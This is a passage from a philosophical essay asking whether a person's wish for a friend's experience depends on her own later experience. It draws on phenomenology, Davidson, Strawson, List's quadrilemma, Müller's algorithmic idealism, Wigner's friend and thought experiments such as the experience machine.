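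Stein also thought that empathy changes how Ana sees herself. According to Calcagno's *Empathy in Edith Stein (1891–1942)*, empathy allows people to grasp themselves as persons. Ana learns that her "here" is somebody else's "there". Like Husserl, Stein concluded that a mind confined to its own point of view would never get beyond the world as it appears to that mind.

Both accounts work best when two people are face to face, but Ana will be travelling on Friday. She won't see Ben weep or smile, and will have only her memories and imagination. Husserl and Stein can reply that the man she thinks about on the train is the one she recognised across the piano. That seems enough to make the wish intelligible, but it requires her recognition of him to last while they are apart.

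### Davidson: what it takes to be wrong

The American philosopher Donald Davidson reached a related conclusion by asking what it takes to have a thought at all. His main statement of it is "Three Varieties of Knowledge", reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001). The three varieties are knowledge of one's own mind, of other minds and of the world around us.

Davidson begins with the claim that a believer has to understand that things may not be as she takes them to be. A sunflower that turns towards a lamp has in a sense made a mistake, but it cannot think that it has made one, so he does not credit it with a belief. Following Wittgenstein, he argues that a solitary creature could not acquire the idea of being mistaken, because it could not tell using a word correctly from only seeming to itself to do so.

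Another problem is how a thought comes to be about one thing rather than another. Suppose that Ana, as a small child, says "cow" whenever a cow is in view. The cow regularly causes her to say it, but so do the light travelling to her eyes and the pattern on her retinas. Nothing in her responses picks out the cow as the thing she means. Now suppose her father also responds to cows and finds her responses similar to one another. If we trace the causes of his responses and hers outwards, the first cause they share is the cow. Each of them reacts to the cow and to the other's reaction, an arrangement Davidson calls triangulation. Once they can talk to each other, Ana may say "cow" when her father says "horse", and she can learn that what she thinks is in the field may differ from what is there.

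If this is right, the three kinds of knowledge depend on one another. Without other people, Ana's thoughts would have no definite content, so she could not know what she thinks. She can find out what others think only by relating what they say and do to things that she and they both encounter, and she needs thoughts of her own to interpret them. Davidson compares the three kinds of knowledge to the legs of a tripod, and Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, emphasises that none of them has priority. Strictly speaking, then, Davidson treats knowledge of other people as no more basic than knowledge of the world.

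Davidson's argument challenges instrumentalists, who take their own inputs as given. He argues that if a creature had never communicated with anyone, nothing would determine whether it was responding to events at the surface of its senses or to things further away, such as cows. Its thoughts would be no more about its inputs than about those distant things. So instrumentalists cannot assume that their own experiences are the one subject they can be sure of thinking about.

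At most, the argument shows that Ana has communicated with somebody, since she could not doubt whether anyone else exists without having learned from others how to think. This may seem to remove her small doubt, but the person she communicated with need not be Ben. The argument is also about beliefs and the meanings of words. Even if Ana and Ben agreed perfectly about which passage is the slow movement, she would not learn from the argument what it is like for him to hear it.

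Several of the steps are open to question. *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), a handout from a university course on other minds, suggests that one may need the idea of objective truth to have the *concept* of belief, but questions whether one needs it merely to have beliefs. Davidson holds that we are not justified in attributing thoughts to creatures that do not communicate, but a dog that runs to the door when it hears a car seems to believe that its owner is home, whether or not it has any notion of error.

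*Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, a reply to a book on Davidson by Verheggen and Myers, raises doubts about his using triangulation to explain, in one argument, both what thoughts are about and where the idea of objectivity comes from. The two explanations do seem separable, since two animals could react to the same cow, and to each other, without either having any idea of a mistake. Perhaps Ana could also acquire that idea by herself, when she puts her foot down for a stair that isn't there. Davidson would rightly answer that a stumble is not yet the thought that one was wrong, but this does not show that only conversation could produce that thought. He admits in his introduction that his case for the close connection between thought and language is not "anything like a demonstration or proof".

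### Strawson: saying "I am happy"

The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson had given a shorter argument in *Individuals* (1959). Latta, in *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, quotes Strawson's own summary of it, which comes to this:

1. Ana can attribute experiences to herself only if she is able to attribute them to other people.
2. To do that, she must be able to pick out others who have experiences.
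3. She cannot pick them out if all she has to go on is that they have experiences.

Heawood (2006), in *Peter Strawson (1919-2006)*, explains the argument using the way we call ourselves and other people happy. If Ana understands the word "happy", she understands something that can be true of various people. If she could apply it only to herself, the "I" in "I am happy" would add nothing, because she would have no one to contrast herself with.

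The third step is about telling people apart. If Ben were a consciousness without a body, Ana could not tell whether one mind or ten were listening from his seat. She can pick him out because he is a person, which for Strawson is a single thing with both physical properties, such as a weight, and mental ones, such as a taste for Brahms. Strawson regarded the concept of a person as basic and thought that we understand the idea of a mind through it.

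On this view, Carnap's instructions are in the wrong order, because they have Ana identify her own feelings before she assigns any to Ben's body. Until she could assign feelings to someone else, she would have had no use for calling any feelings hers. Carnap partly accepted this when he described the original experiences as having no subject. Ayer's early theory fares worse, because it gives "in pain" one meaning for Ana and another for Ben.

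Strawson's opponents can reply that the first step requires less than he thought. To understand "happy" as a general word, Ana needs the idea that there could be other subjects, but she may not need to be able to find one. The last person alive could presumably still think "I am unhappy". This reply limits what the argument can prove, but it doesn't affect Ana's preference, because having that preference depends only on her conception of other people. In any case, Strawson said he was trying to set out how we actually think about the world.

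### Wittgenstein and Cavell: no theory that Ben has a mind

Husserl, Davidson and Strawson offer arguments about how the thought of another person is possible, but Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether Ana's dealings with Ben depend on a thought. In *Philosophical Investigations* he describes his attitude towards another man as an attitude towards a soul, and adds that he is "not of the opinion" that the man has one. We can support an opinion with evidence and give it up when the evidence changes. He invites readers to tell themselves, among people in the street, that the children over there are mere automata, and predicts that the words will become meaningless or give them an uncanny feeling.

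On this view, Ana is already treating Ben as having a mind when she teases him, lowers her voice when he is tired, or feels ashamed that she forgot his birthday. She did not first conclude that he has a mind and then begin to care about him. She may be unable to give a philosopher a theory behind how she treats him, but that does not make her friendship any worse.

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell developed this idea in his essay *Knowing and Acknowledging* (1969). Someone may know that he is late and still not acknowledge it. Cavell thought that another person's pain also calls for acknowledgment, which requires a response and not merely a correct belief. A person may fail to respond out of coldness or exhaustion, and more information would not help. He suspected that sceptics about other minds misdescribe a difficulty in how they relate to other people as a gap in their knowledge.

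This explains why Ana would find it strange to attach a probability to Ben's having experiences, but not why she wishes him well. Caligula also has an attitude towards a soul, since he would get no pleasure from tormenting something he regarded as a puppet. Cavell's acknowledgment requires a response to suffering, but a cruel response shows as clearly as a kind one that the person responding recognises the suffering.

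People can also be mistaken in their attitudes. Suppose Ben died last winter and his cousin has been answering Ana's letters in his name. Ana would feel the same shame and affection as she does now, and she would still hope that Ben enjoys the concert, but her hope could not come true. Wittgenstein and Cavell help explain what it is for Ana to have this hope, but they explain much less about what would fulfil it.

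### How we come by an idea and what fulfils a wish

A realist could accept nearly everything in these accounts and still deny that they affect the question, because an account of how we acquire a concept does not tell us what satisfies a preference that involves it. Ana may have learned to distinguish truth from error by talking to her father about cows, but whether Ben hears the concert on Friday does not depend on her father.

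Husserl and Davidson would reply that their claims are not about how children develop. Husserl calls his work a static analysis and expressly denies that he is tracing a development in time. He would start with Ana's fully formed experience of the world and examine what belongs to it. Davidson does discuss learning, but he claims that triangulation determines what a thought is about. A preference has a satisfaction condition only because it has a content, so if nothing gave content to Ana's thought about Ben, there would be no fact about what would fulfil her wish.

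This is a good reply, but it proves less than one might hope. Davidson compares the agreement of different speakers to the metal standard kept at Sèvres in France, which once defined the kilogram. It made no sense to ask whether that standard weighed a kilogram, but whether a bag of flour weighed one still depended on the flour. Similarly, Ana may need other people to have any standard of truth, but the truth about Friday evening still depends on where Ben goes and what he hears.

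The realist's argument from satisfaction conditions therefore holds. Ana must still distinguish between Ben hearing the concert and her believing that he heard it, and Davidson in particular explains how she could have learned to do so. She does not need to derive the distinction from a theory of the objective world.

### Whether a shared reality drops out

None of these philosophers gives up a shared reality altogether. Davidson keeps all three claims the phrase can cover. He holds that his three varieties of knowledge concern aspects of one reality, and that whether something is true does not depend on anybody's believing it. For Strawson, the shared world is there from the beginning, since Ana identifies other people by their bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* lists both body and person among the core concepts he thought we cannot avoid using.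 As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he later argued that to think of oneself as an enduring subject, one must recognise objects independent of oneself.

Husserl departs furthest from common sense. He thinks that the objective world has no meaning or existence for us except through what subjects could experience in harmony with one another. Zahavi's *Husserl's Phenomenology* quotes a passage in which Husserl says that everything objective gets its sense and validity from the community of subjects. This amounts to giving up the external-world claim, as Berkeley did. Berkeley could appeal to God for a common world, but Husserl appeals only to the way different people's experiences fit together. The fit need not be perfect, since he allows that some things appear differently to people who are blind or deaf and treats such differences as departures from a norm that people already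 share.

He also keeps the other-minds claim, although his wording can suggest otherwise. He writes that Ana "constitutes" Ben within her own experience. By this he means that the thought of someone else gets its sense in her experience, and that this sense rules out Ben being a part of her.

Someone who denies that there is an objective world can therefore start by recognising Ben. But if he recognises Ben as a person who sees the same piano from the other side, he has already accepted a shared world, though perhaps not one that could exist without any minds. The realist allowed that a philosopher who believed in many minds with nothing to connect them could still want Ben to have a certain musical experience. If Strawson is right, that philosopher could not even wish for this, because he would have no way to make the wish about Ben.

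## The view that each person has a point of view and no single set of facts covers them all

A complete account of Friday evening would record what the orchestra plays, where Ben sits and what he feels when the slow movement begins. It would also record that a woman named Ana is on a train, listening to the wheels. Ana could read the whole account and still learn something when she realised that she was the woman on the train. *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness* (List, 2024) quotes a 1965 passage in which Thomas Nagel makes this point. Nagel says that after describing everyone in the world and all their thoughts, you have still not said which of them you are.

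Many philosophers think this is only a point about the word "I", not about the world. Others think that some facts hold only from a point of view, so no single list can contain them all. They reject the single-facts claim but can keep the other-minds claim. According to Sedivy (2009), in *Nagel*, even Nagel's realism leans toward this view. On her reading of his later work, people are contained in the world, but no objective viewpoint could take in all of reality, because reality includes many subjective viewpoints and whatever is evident from them.

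On this view, it is natural to say that Ana wants it to be true that, from Ben's point of view, the concert is being heard. It is not yet clear whether this captures what she ordinarily means, or whether connecting his point of view to hers reintroduces the shared facts the view was meant to avoid.

### Four claims that conflict

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, maps the disagreement with four claims that each seem plausible:

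- First-person realism: every conscious subject has first-personal facts.
- Non-solipsism: there really are at least two conscious subjects.
- Non-fragmentation: within any one world, all the facts are compossible.
- One world: there is a single world, and nothing real lies outside it.

Facts are compossible if they can all hold together. A fact is first-personal if it can hold from one subject's perspective but not from another's.

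Suppose that at nine o'clock Ben's complete state of consciousness is H and Ana's is T. If non-solipsism is true, both are real subjects. By first-person realism, there is a fact Ben would express as "I am in state H" and another Ana would express as "I am in state T." Nobody can be in two complete states of consciousness at once, so the two facts cannot both hold from the same perspective. If one world contains both, its facts are not jointly possible, and non-fragmentation is false. If they belong to different worlds, there is more than one world, contrary to the fourth claim. The four claims are therefore inconsistent, though any three of them are consistent.

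List agrees that "I am in state H" is true from Ben's perspective, that "I am in state T" is true from Ana's, and that these two claims are compatible. But he points out that both claims are third-personal, because they remain true whichever perspective one takes up, so they do not state the facts that first-person realism is about.

This answer matters for Ana because "from Ben's point of view, the concert is being heard" has the same form. By List's test it is a fact for everyone, and it holds on the train as well as in the hall. Ana can therefore state her wish in terms of shared facts, even if some other facts aren't shared. She isn't wishing that "I am hearing the concert" were true from her own point of view.

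### What Ana can say if she gives up one of the claims

Most philosophers of mind avoid the conflict by rejecting first-person realism. They hold that "I am in state H", said by Ben, and "Ben is in state H" describe the same fact. List observes that dualists, who think that experience is something beyond the physical, usually reject it too, because they want one coherent world that contains everybody's experiences. If these philosophers are right, Ana's wish is what the realist said it was.

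Caspar Hare (not the R. M. Hare who wrote about the bicycle) gives up non-solipsism in *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects* (2009). As List explains the theory, which Hare calls egocentric presentism, only my experiences have the property of being present. If Ana accepted the theory, she would say that her own toothache is present and Ben's is absent, without adding that Ben's is present to him. Hare finds it amazing that, for millions of years before he existed, creatures lived and died without any present experiences.

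Hare allows that other people are sentient in a functional sense, so Ben takes in the sounds, recognises the tune and talks about it afterwards. Ana can also imagine how things would be from his perspective, but she would be imagining something like a fiction. If she says "from Ben's point of view, the concert is being heard", she is describing either how Ben functions or a story about him. Lewis's robot, which behaves as we do but feels nothing, could fulfil a wish understood in either of these ways.

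Giovanni Merlo defends a milder theory, on which each person's point of view is privileged only subjectively. Ana is special only from her own point of view, and Ben can say the same of himself. This leaves Ana less alone than Hare's theory does, provided that Ben really has a point of view.

In his 2005 essay "Tense and Reality", Kit Fine describes a way to include everyone's first-personal facts in reality by giving up non-fragmentation. Reality then divides into fragments that are each coherent but do not form a coherent whole. Fine does not endorse the theory, but he recommends a version of it to anyone inclined to believe in first-personal facts. Lipman leans towards it and proposes that whatever holds from any subject's standpoint is part of reality. If "I am hearing the concert" holds from Ben's standpoint, then it is a fact, although it cannot belong to the same fragment as Ana's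 facts.

This gives Ana everything she could want for Ben, but it has a serious logical drawback. List notes that philosophers would have to revise their idea of a world, since they normally hold that a collection of incompatible facts could not exist. Lipman's rule also starts from statements about what holds from which standpoint. By List's test, these statements are true from every standpoint, so the fragments still have facts in common.

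List tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is one world. He represents each subject's world as a pair ⟨*w*, *p*⟩, where *w* contains every fact that holds from all perspectives and *p* is that subject's whole perspective. Ana's world and Ben's have the same *w* but a different *p*. Both worlds are real, but only one is present for each of them. These pairs resemble the centred worlds that Greaves and Lederman used for preferences, except that List thinks the pairs really exist. In *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, List (2022) says that a shared "third-personal world" joins the separate worlds, so his theory still includes shared facts. The orchestra, the ticket and Ben's presence in the hall all belong to *w*.

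But *w* may not be enough for Ana. Hare could accept much the same *w* if he could understand "Ben hears the concert" in his functional sense. He and List disagree about whether Ben's own world is real, and Ana needs List to be right that it is. If it is true from every perspective that Ben's world is real, that is one more shared fact, and the one she cares about most. If it is true only from some perspectives, it might be false from Ana's, which would leave her with Hare's theory. List calls his proposal counterintuitive and does not claim to have fully defended it.

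### Starting from what one will experience next

The physicist Markus Müller gives up more than List does. His theory doesn't treat the shared world as fundamental, so he has to explain why there seems to be one. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) replaces the question "What is the case in the world?" with "What should I expect to experience next?" He thinks the second question always has an objective answer, even when nobody else could check it, so his view differs from instrumentalism, although it sounds similar.

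He begins with two postulates. The first is that a person at a given moment is a pattern, which he calls a *self state*. It is like the pattern of connections in a brain, except that it need not be located anywhere. The second is that a person moves from one self state to another, and the chance of each possible next state is whatever a universal method of induction would predict from the present one. Such a method finds regularities in any data and extends them.

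Müller's *bit model* makes this precise. A self state is a string of 0s and 1s, and each new moment adds a digit. To find the chance that the next digit is 1, we imagine running random programs on a universal computer, keep only the runs that print the existing string, and count how often the next digit is 1. A particular program of *n* digits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs count for much more than long ones. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses usually has to list them all.

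An external world emerges from this because short programs contribute most to the person's chances. Let μ be any process that a computer could simulate, and let *K*(μ) be the length of the shortest program that describes it. Müller proves that, with probability at least 2 to the power of −*K*(μ), the person's chances will converge to those μ would produce. A process that takes 10 binary digits to describe therefore has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of becoming the person's apparent world, and one that takes 20 has at least about a one in a million chance. Once this happens, the person can regard herself as living inside a larger process with simple laws, and her predictions will succeed.

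The theory so far could describe someone who is completely alone. Müller addresses this worry with the example of a friend, and we can put Ben in the friend's place. Ana sees a body in her world whose brain carries a self state *x*. We need to distinguish two probabilities:

- *P*₃ᵣ𝒹(*y*|*x*) is the chance, according to the laws of Ana's world, that the pattern in Ben's brain will change from *x* to *y*.
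- *P*₁ₛₜ(*y*|*x*) is the chance, according to the second postulate, that someone who is in state *x* will be in state *y* next.

If both probabilities are 95 per cent for states of hearing the slow movement, then Ana sees a man who is very likely to hear it, and the person in state *x* is just as likely to find himself hearing it. Müller has to derive this match, which most people would take for granted. He argues that if *x* contains enough information, including Ben's memories of how his surroundings behave, a universal method of induction applied to *x* alone will recover the laws of Ana's world and give the same predictions as those laws. In the bit model, he proves that the two probabilities converge as Ben's state accumulates more data. Ana can then make Ben happy by hugging the body she sees, and Müller says that they share a world.

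The match fails when *x* is too simple for induction to recover the world in which Ana sees it. Müller calls the result a *probabilistic changeling*, after the infants that demons in European folklore substituted for human children. He imagines a computer that simulates a world containing an intelligent being called Charlie. Someone then puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. The being on the screen will almost certainly be astonished. But nothing in Charlie's earlier state suggested a rabbit, so by the second postulate, a person in that state will probably continue to experience a world without one. Müller thinks the astonished being is conscious, remembers Charlie's life and feels like Charlie's rightful successor, but is not what someone in Charlie's position should have expected to become.

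Müller treats Boltzmann brains in the same way. An ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain, which forms by chance, may have the same self state, but physics predicts very different futures for them. Those futures cannot both match the single set of first-person chances. Induction predicts that an orderly past will continue, so the Boltzmann brain is the changeling, the one whose physical future doesn't match those chances, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

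Ana can state a version of her wish in this theory, namely that someone in Ben's present state will go on to states of hearing the concert. Under the ordinary conditions in which Müller expects a match, she can pursue that by posting the ticket. Ben's prospects do not depend on her beliefs, so the other-minds claim still holds in a new form. The theory also has shared facts, although they are more abstract than facts about halls and orchestras. The self states and the rule that gives their chances are the same for everyone, and so is the relation between *P*₁ₛₜ and *P*₃ᵣ𝒹.

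Still, Müller's result compares chances, and two fair coins have the same chances but can land differently. If Ana sees Ben weep at the slow movement, she can infer from the match that someone in his earlier state was likely to have that experience. But she wanted him to hear it, not just to be likely to hear it. The difference is small when both probabilities are close to one, but it remains. If Ben became a changeling, her wish would also become two separate wishes, one for the man in the seat and one for the person whose state he had carried on Thursday.

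The theory is highly speculative. Müller describes it as a framework with many possible versions and calls the bit model preliminary. In that model, a self state keeps a complete record of all earlier ones, which is plainly untrue of human beings, and he is working on a replacement that allows forgetting. He also built the theory to agree with ordinary physics in the laboratory, so ordinary experiments cannot support it. Its distinctive predictions are mainly about cases that an outsider could not check.

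### Wigner's friend

Physicists have their own reason to wonder whether one set of facts covers everyone. It comes from a thought experiment that Eugene Wigner published in the early 1960s, in which one observer watches another. With Ben as the friend and Ana as Wigner, it goes like this:

1. A particle is in an equal superposition of two states, 0 and 1. A measurement will give either result with a probability of one half.
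2. Ben measures the particle in a sealed laboratory and sees 0. He predicts that if he repeats the measurement, he will certainly get 0 again.
3. Ana is outside. She knows that he has made the measurement, but no signal reaches her. She applies quantum theory to everything in the laboratory, including Ben. It gives her a superposition of "the particle is in state 0 and Ben saw 0" and "the particle is in state 1 and Ben saw 1".
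4. If she now measures the particle, she expects 0 or 1 with a probability of one half each. For the same measurement, Ben expects 0.

Ana's situation seems to involve more than a lack of information. In principle, she could perform an interference experiment on the whole laboratory, and quantum theory predicts results that she would not ordinarily expect if the laboratory were in one of two conditions and she did not know which. Nobody can do this with a person. Adlam and Rovelli (2022) point out in *Information is Physical* that it would take microscopic control far beyond present techniques.

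One can accept all four steps and still believe in a single set of facts. Adlam (2025), in *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics Exhibit?*, argues that the case only requires Ana and Ben to use different quantum states when predicting their own measurements. Those states conflict if a quantum state describes what the particle is like, but they need not if it describes how the particle would respond to a particular observer. On the second reading, Ben's result can be a fact for everybody. Two older interpretations, Everett's many-worlds theory and the de Broglie–Bohm theory, also explain the different predictions without making facts relative.

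### Whether observers can learn one another's results

QBism, which began as "quantum Bayesianism", treats both predictions and results as personal. In *Respecting One's Fellow* (2020), DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack treat a quantum state as the judgement of the person who uses it, and a measurement outcome as that person's own experience. Ben has had an experience of seeing 0 and Ana has not, so they have nothing to disagree about. *Perspectival Quantum Realism* (2022) explains that the two quantum states are the opinions of two people, not rival descriptions of the laboratory. DeBrota and his co-authors insist that the two people have equal status, so when Ana acts on Ben, he can just as well regard himself as acting on her.

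A QBist can easily say that Ben hears the concert from his own point of view, because in QBism an outcome is somebody's experience. It is harder to say how Ana finds out. If she asks Ben, his answer is an outcome for her, and so an experience of hers. Mohrhoff (2020) explains that for QBists, experience is at first yours or mine and becomes ours through communication. He thinks this leaves open whether people experience one world or only their private worlds. Erwin Schrödinger similarly thought that speech, gesture and pointing establish an agreement between people without breaking down the division between their minds, and that appealing to a real external world merely restates the agreement.

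Critics doubt that QBists can leave the matter open. *QBism* (2014), a critical appraisal, asks how several people could perform a measurement together. We have to mention magnets and beam splitters to describe what an experimenter did, and the author argues that this places both the action and its result in one objective world. Another critic, Khrennikov, bases an objection on Ozawa's theorem about when measurement outcomes are intersubjective. *When will two agents agree on a quantum measurement outcome?* (2023) addresses the same question from the QBist side. However that dispute is resolved, the claim that Ana and Ben are on an equal footing is about both of them, and a QBist presumably does not mean that it is true only for Ana.

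Relational quantum mechanics has less to do with minds. In *Relational Quantum Mechanics*, Carlo Rovelli proposed saying "we have information that the spin is up" instead of "the spin is up", because someone else may have different information. In the version that became standard, facts themselves are relative to an observer, which can be any physical system, even a single atom.

Rovelli later thought that this version cut observers off from one another. Suppose Ana opens the laboratory, measures the particle and gets 0. She then asks Ben what he saw, and hears him say "0". The theory guarantees that these two results will agree. But it also included a rule that one may compare two observers' accounts only relative to a third, so there is no fact about whether the result Ben got before she came in, as he experienced it, matches what Ana heard. A third person who came to check would only get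 more results of his own. Adlam and Rovelli conclude that nobody but Ben could ever learn what Ben saw, since however he tried to report a disagreement, everyone would perceive him as agreeing. They add that a person's past self counts as another observer, so she could not even trust her own memories. Someone in that position would have no good reason to believe the theory, because its evidence comes from many people's experiments.

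This version also fails to express Ana's wish. Every statement has to be relative to some system, including "relative to Ben, the concert is being heard". Ana can say that this is true relative to her, but that describes what she would find in her dealings with him. Her wish is then about her own experience again, as it was for the instrumentalist who counted only what she would observe.

Adlam and Rovelli therefore replace the rule about comparisons with a postulate of *cross-perspective links*. If Ben has measured something and nothing has destroyed his record of it, anyone who measures the record will get the same result Ben got. This lets Ana learn what he saw. They acknowledge that the postulate also makes his seeing it a fact that does not depend on the observer. Quantum states are still relative, just as "my mother" refers to different women when different people say it, but this is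 compatible with a common world.

Rovelli has since formulated a weaker postulate, on which the match itself holds only relative to some system. Adlam argues that this does not solve the original problem. A match that holds relative to Ana is again a fact about her perspective. Other physicists reject the stronger postulate, and the dispute continues. *Relational Quantum Mechanics with Cross-Perspective Links Postulate* (2023) is subtitled "an Internally Inconsistent Scheme".

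A larger version of Wigner's experiment, which Müller describes in his paper on algorithmic idealism, shows what we may have to give up to keep such links. Two friends in sealed laboratories far apart each measure one of a pair of entangled particles, whose results are correlated. Outside each laboratory, an experimenter either asks the friend what he saw and writes down the answer, or performs a different measurement on the whole laboratory, which disturbs the friend's record. The experimenters repeat this many times. If their results exceed a mathematical limit, as quantum theory allows, then no single assignment of probabilities to all four people's results can account for them unless one of two principles is false. One is locality, meaning that a choice made at one laboratory does not affect what happens at the other. The other is that the experimenters' choices are independent of the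 particles they are about to measure.

Suppose that "from the friend's point of view, the result was 0" is a shared fact, as it would be by List's test. Then every repetition has four definite results, which have joint frequencies over many repetitions. If the friends' answers are also reliable, we have what the argument rules out. So anyone who wants both shared facts about how things are for each friend and a reliable way to learn them must give up one of the two principles. Followers of de Broglie and Bohm give up locality, and Adlam notes that their theory requires a preferred frame of reference, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

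The argument applies only to sealed laboratories. A concert leaves traces in the air, on the ticket and in the memory of the woman in the next seat, and Müller observes that human beings could share everything they have experienced so far with everyone else. Ordinary probabilities are enough for such cases. Ana might doubt Ben's letter because friends sometimes tell polite lies, but the argument gives her no reason to doubt it.

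## Do people care about what happens to others when they will never find out?

If Ana could count on learning the truth, she would make the same choices whether her preference was about Ben's evening or about her own later beliefs. To distinguish these preferences, philosophers have invented cases in which someone must choose between how things are for another person and how they will seem to herself. Psychologists and economists have tried something similar with student volunteers.

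### The sister on Mars

One case comes from the online debate in which a sceptic about preferences compared people to thermostats. A being that always keeps its word offers a man two futures. In one, his sister lives well on Mars but can never contact him again. In the other, she dies, and a chatbot with no feelings impersonates her in cheerful weekly conversations. Whichever he picks, he will forget the offer at once. The debater who proposed the case said he would pick Mars without needing to think about it.

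If the brother cared only about his own future experiences, choosing Mars would be a serious mistake. He would hear nothing for fifty years, while the chatbot would give him about 2,600 pleasant conversations without his ever suspecting anything. Since he will forget the offer, he cannot expect to feel proud or guilty about his choice.

The sceptic replied that the brother is avoiding his own distress, because the thought of having his sister killed hurts him now, more than losing touch with her does. The sceptic added that picking Mars lets him feel like a loving brother for a moment, and that if he really cared, he would have asked whether his sister would rather die than spend her life there.

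The complaint about not asking fails because the brother already knows that his sister will be well. The point about distress is more interesting, but it doesn't explain why he is distressed. The thought of the chatbot distresses him because he cares whether his sister lives. If he wanted only pleasant conversations, he would have little reason to mind the switch. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, distinguish the claim that reaching a goal always brings pleasure from the claim that pleasure is always the goal. The brother may well feel relieved when he picks Mars, but that could be because he is getting what he wants for her.

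As with grief and fear, a drug can separate the feeling from the wish. If the being offered the brother such a drug before he decided, he could take it, choose the chatbot without distress, and have the conversations too. Presumably he would refuse it. A sceptic who replies that the thought of taking the drug also distresses the brother is inventing a new feeling to fit each choice, as the philosophers did with the stamp collector's counters.

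The sceptic's reply may be a good account of what motivates the brother, since his present feelings probably do move him, but it fails as an account of what he wants. His feelings favour Mars only because of a difference in his sister's life that he will never experience.

However, the brother might refuse the chatbot simply because he thinks killing is wrong, since he would have to have his sister killed to get it. Batson and Shaw allow for motives like this, which aim to uphold a principle rather than to benefit anyone. We can avoid this problem by reversing the case. Suppose the sister died a year ago and the chatbot has been talking to her brother ever since. The being now offers to bring her back to life on Mars, but the brother's conversations with the chatbot would end. Nobody has to die, and a brother who accepts gives up a pleasure for someone he will never hear from.

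### The automatic sweetheart

The American philosopher William James was a pragmatist, who judged ideas by the difference they would make in practice. He had suggested that "God" and "matter" could count as two names for the same thing as long as nothing different followed from them for the future. In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), he admits that he soon saw a flaw in this when he thought of an "automatic sweetheart", a body without a soul that laughs, talks, blushes and nurses her lover exactly as a conscious woman would.

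James was sure that nobody would regard an automatic sweetheart, one without consciousness, as the full equivalent of a conscious one, because people crave sympathy, love and admiration, and value kind behaviour mainly as a sign of the consciousness they believe is behind it. He concluded that believing one's sweetheart was automatic would not work in practice.

James's explanation is close to the view that preferences concern only one's own experience, because it depends on how the *belief* would affect the lover. It works well if he finds out. But suppose we ask him today about next year, when either his sweetheart will still be with him or an automaton will have replaced her without his ever noticing. He would surely prefer the future with her in it, but James's explanation doesn't account for that preference, because he will have the comforting belief that James says he needs in both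 futures.

James's lover also wants to be loved, which is something for himself. If he wants her to enjoy her birthday, he wants something for another person. An automaton in her place would unwrap the presents with every sign of delight, but nobody would be enjoying them.

An instrumentalist who counts what a person *would* have observed can account for the case of the sister, because her brother could have travelled to Mars and looked. That answer fails for the automaton, as it did for Lewis's robot, because the lover is already in the room and can look as closely as he likes.

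### The experience machine and one's friends

The best-known case of this kind is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which Hawkins (2016) describes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*. In the thought experiment, neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. Once inside, you forget that you are there. Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug in for life, and he was confident that most would not. He was arguing against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure makes a life go well for the person living it.

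Hawkins doubts that a person's refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine would refute hedonism, because people want things besides their own welfare. Someone might stay out because she couldn't help anyone from inside, even if she believed that the machine would be best for her. Nozick foresaw this objection and told his readers to imagine that no one else needs help.

That instruction makes sense if the question is what makes a life go well, but it removes the kind of preference that Ana has. To restore it, suppose that Ben needs an operation and that Ana can afford either the operation or the machine, but not both. In the machine she would seem to remember having paid for the operation, and she would enjoy what seemed to be Ben's gratitude for the rest of her life. If her preferences concerned only her own experiences, she should choose the machine. A sceptic could again say that she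 stays out to avoid distress, but that distress, like the brother's, needs to be explained by what she wants for Ben.

Hawkins says that she would refuse to enter the machine, even with a guarantee that the people she loves would be all right. She thinks that part of loving someone is wanting to know what happens to them, which is different from wanting them to be well. The machine is therefore a poor test of whether people care about what they will never discover, since a woman might stay out to keep getting news of her friends. The sister on Mars is a better test in this respect, because the brother gives up all further news of her in either future.

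We can also ask what Ana would want if Ben were the one in the tank. Hawkins adapts an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp about twin girls. Molly lives happily in the ordinary world and dies at 100. Scientists take Polly away at birth and attach her to a machine that gives her the same experiences as Molly, moment for moment, until she also dies at 100. Hawkins prefers this version because the reader only has to compare two finished lives. Nobody chooses whether to enter the machine, so fear that it is faulty or a wish to help others cannot distort the answer.

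If Ben hears Friday's concert as Polly would, Ana gets her wish if she wanted him to have a certain musical experience, but not if she wanted him to hear these musicians. Whether she gets it doesn't depend on her finding out. A hedonist who thinks Polly's life is just as good as Molly's can therefore still care about a friend he will never see again. He believes that only experiences matter to how well a life goes, but he cares about his friend's experiences as well as his own.

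Felipe De Brigard asked students a reversed version of Nozick's question in studies published in 2010. According to Hawkins, he asked them to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine and could now leave it. One version of the story gave no information about the life outside, another suggested that it was bad, and a third that it was good. The students' answers were divided and varied with what they had heard about the outside life.

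De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, people's tendency to overvalue what they already have, which would make them as reluctant to leave the machine as to enter it. If he is right, a refusal to plug in is weak evidence that people care whether their friends are real. His studies are not much evidence that people don't care, either, because students who chose to stay may have been attached to their companions in the machine, and leaving would have meant losing every companion they could remember. Hawkins adds that the machine in these stories had supplied an ordinary mixture of good and bad, so the answers don't show whether people think a perfect machine would give them the best possible life.

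Status quo bias could also affect the original choice about the sister, since she is alive and picking Mars keeps her alive. In the reversed case, the bias favors keeping the chatbot, because the brother is used to it. If he would still give up the conversations to bring her back, status quo bias does not explain his choice.

### A colony nobody can hear from

The brother could in principle have gone to Mars. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, considers people whom nobody back home could ever observe, even in principle. He starts with a particle of light that he sends towards the empty space between clusters of galaxies. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, nothing that happens to the particle after a certain time can ever affect him. He asks whether he should believe that the particle disappears at that time.

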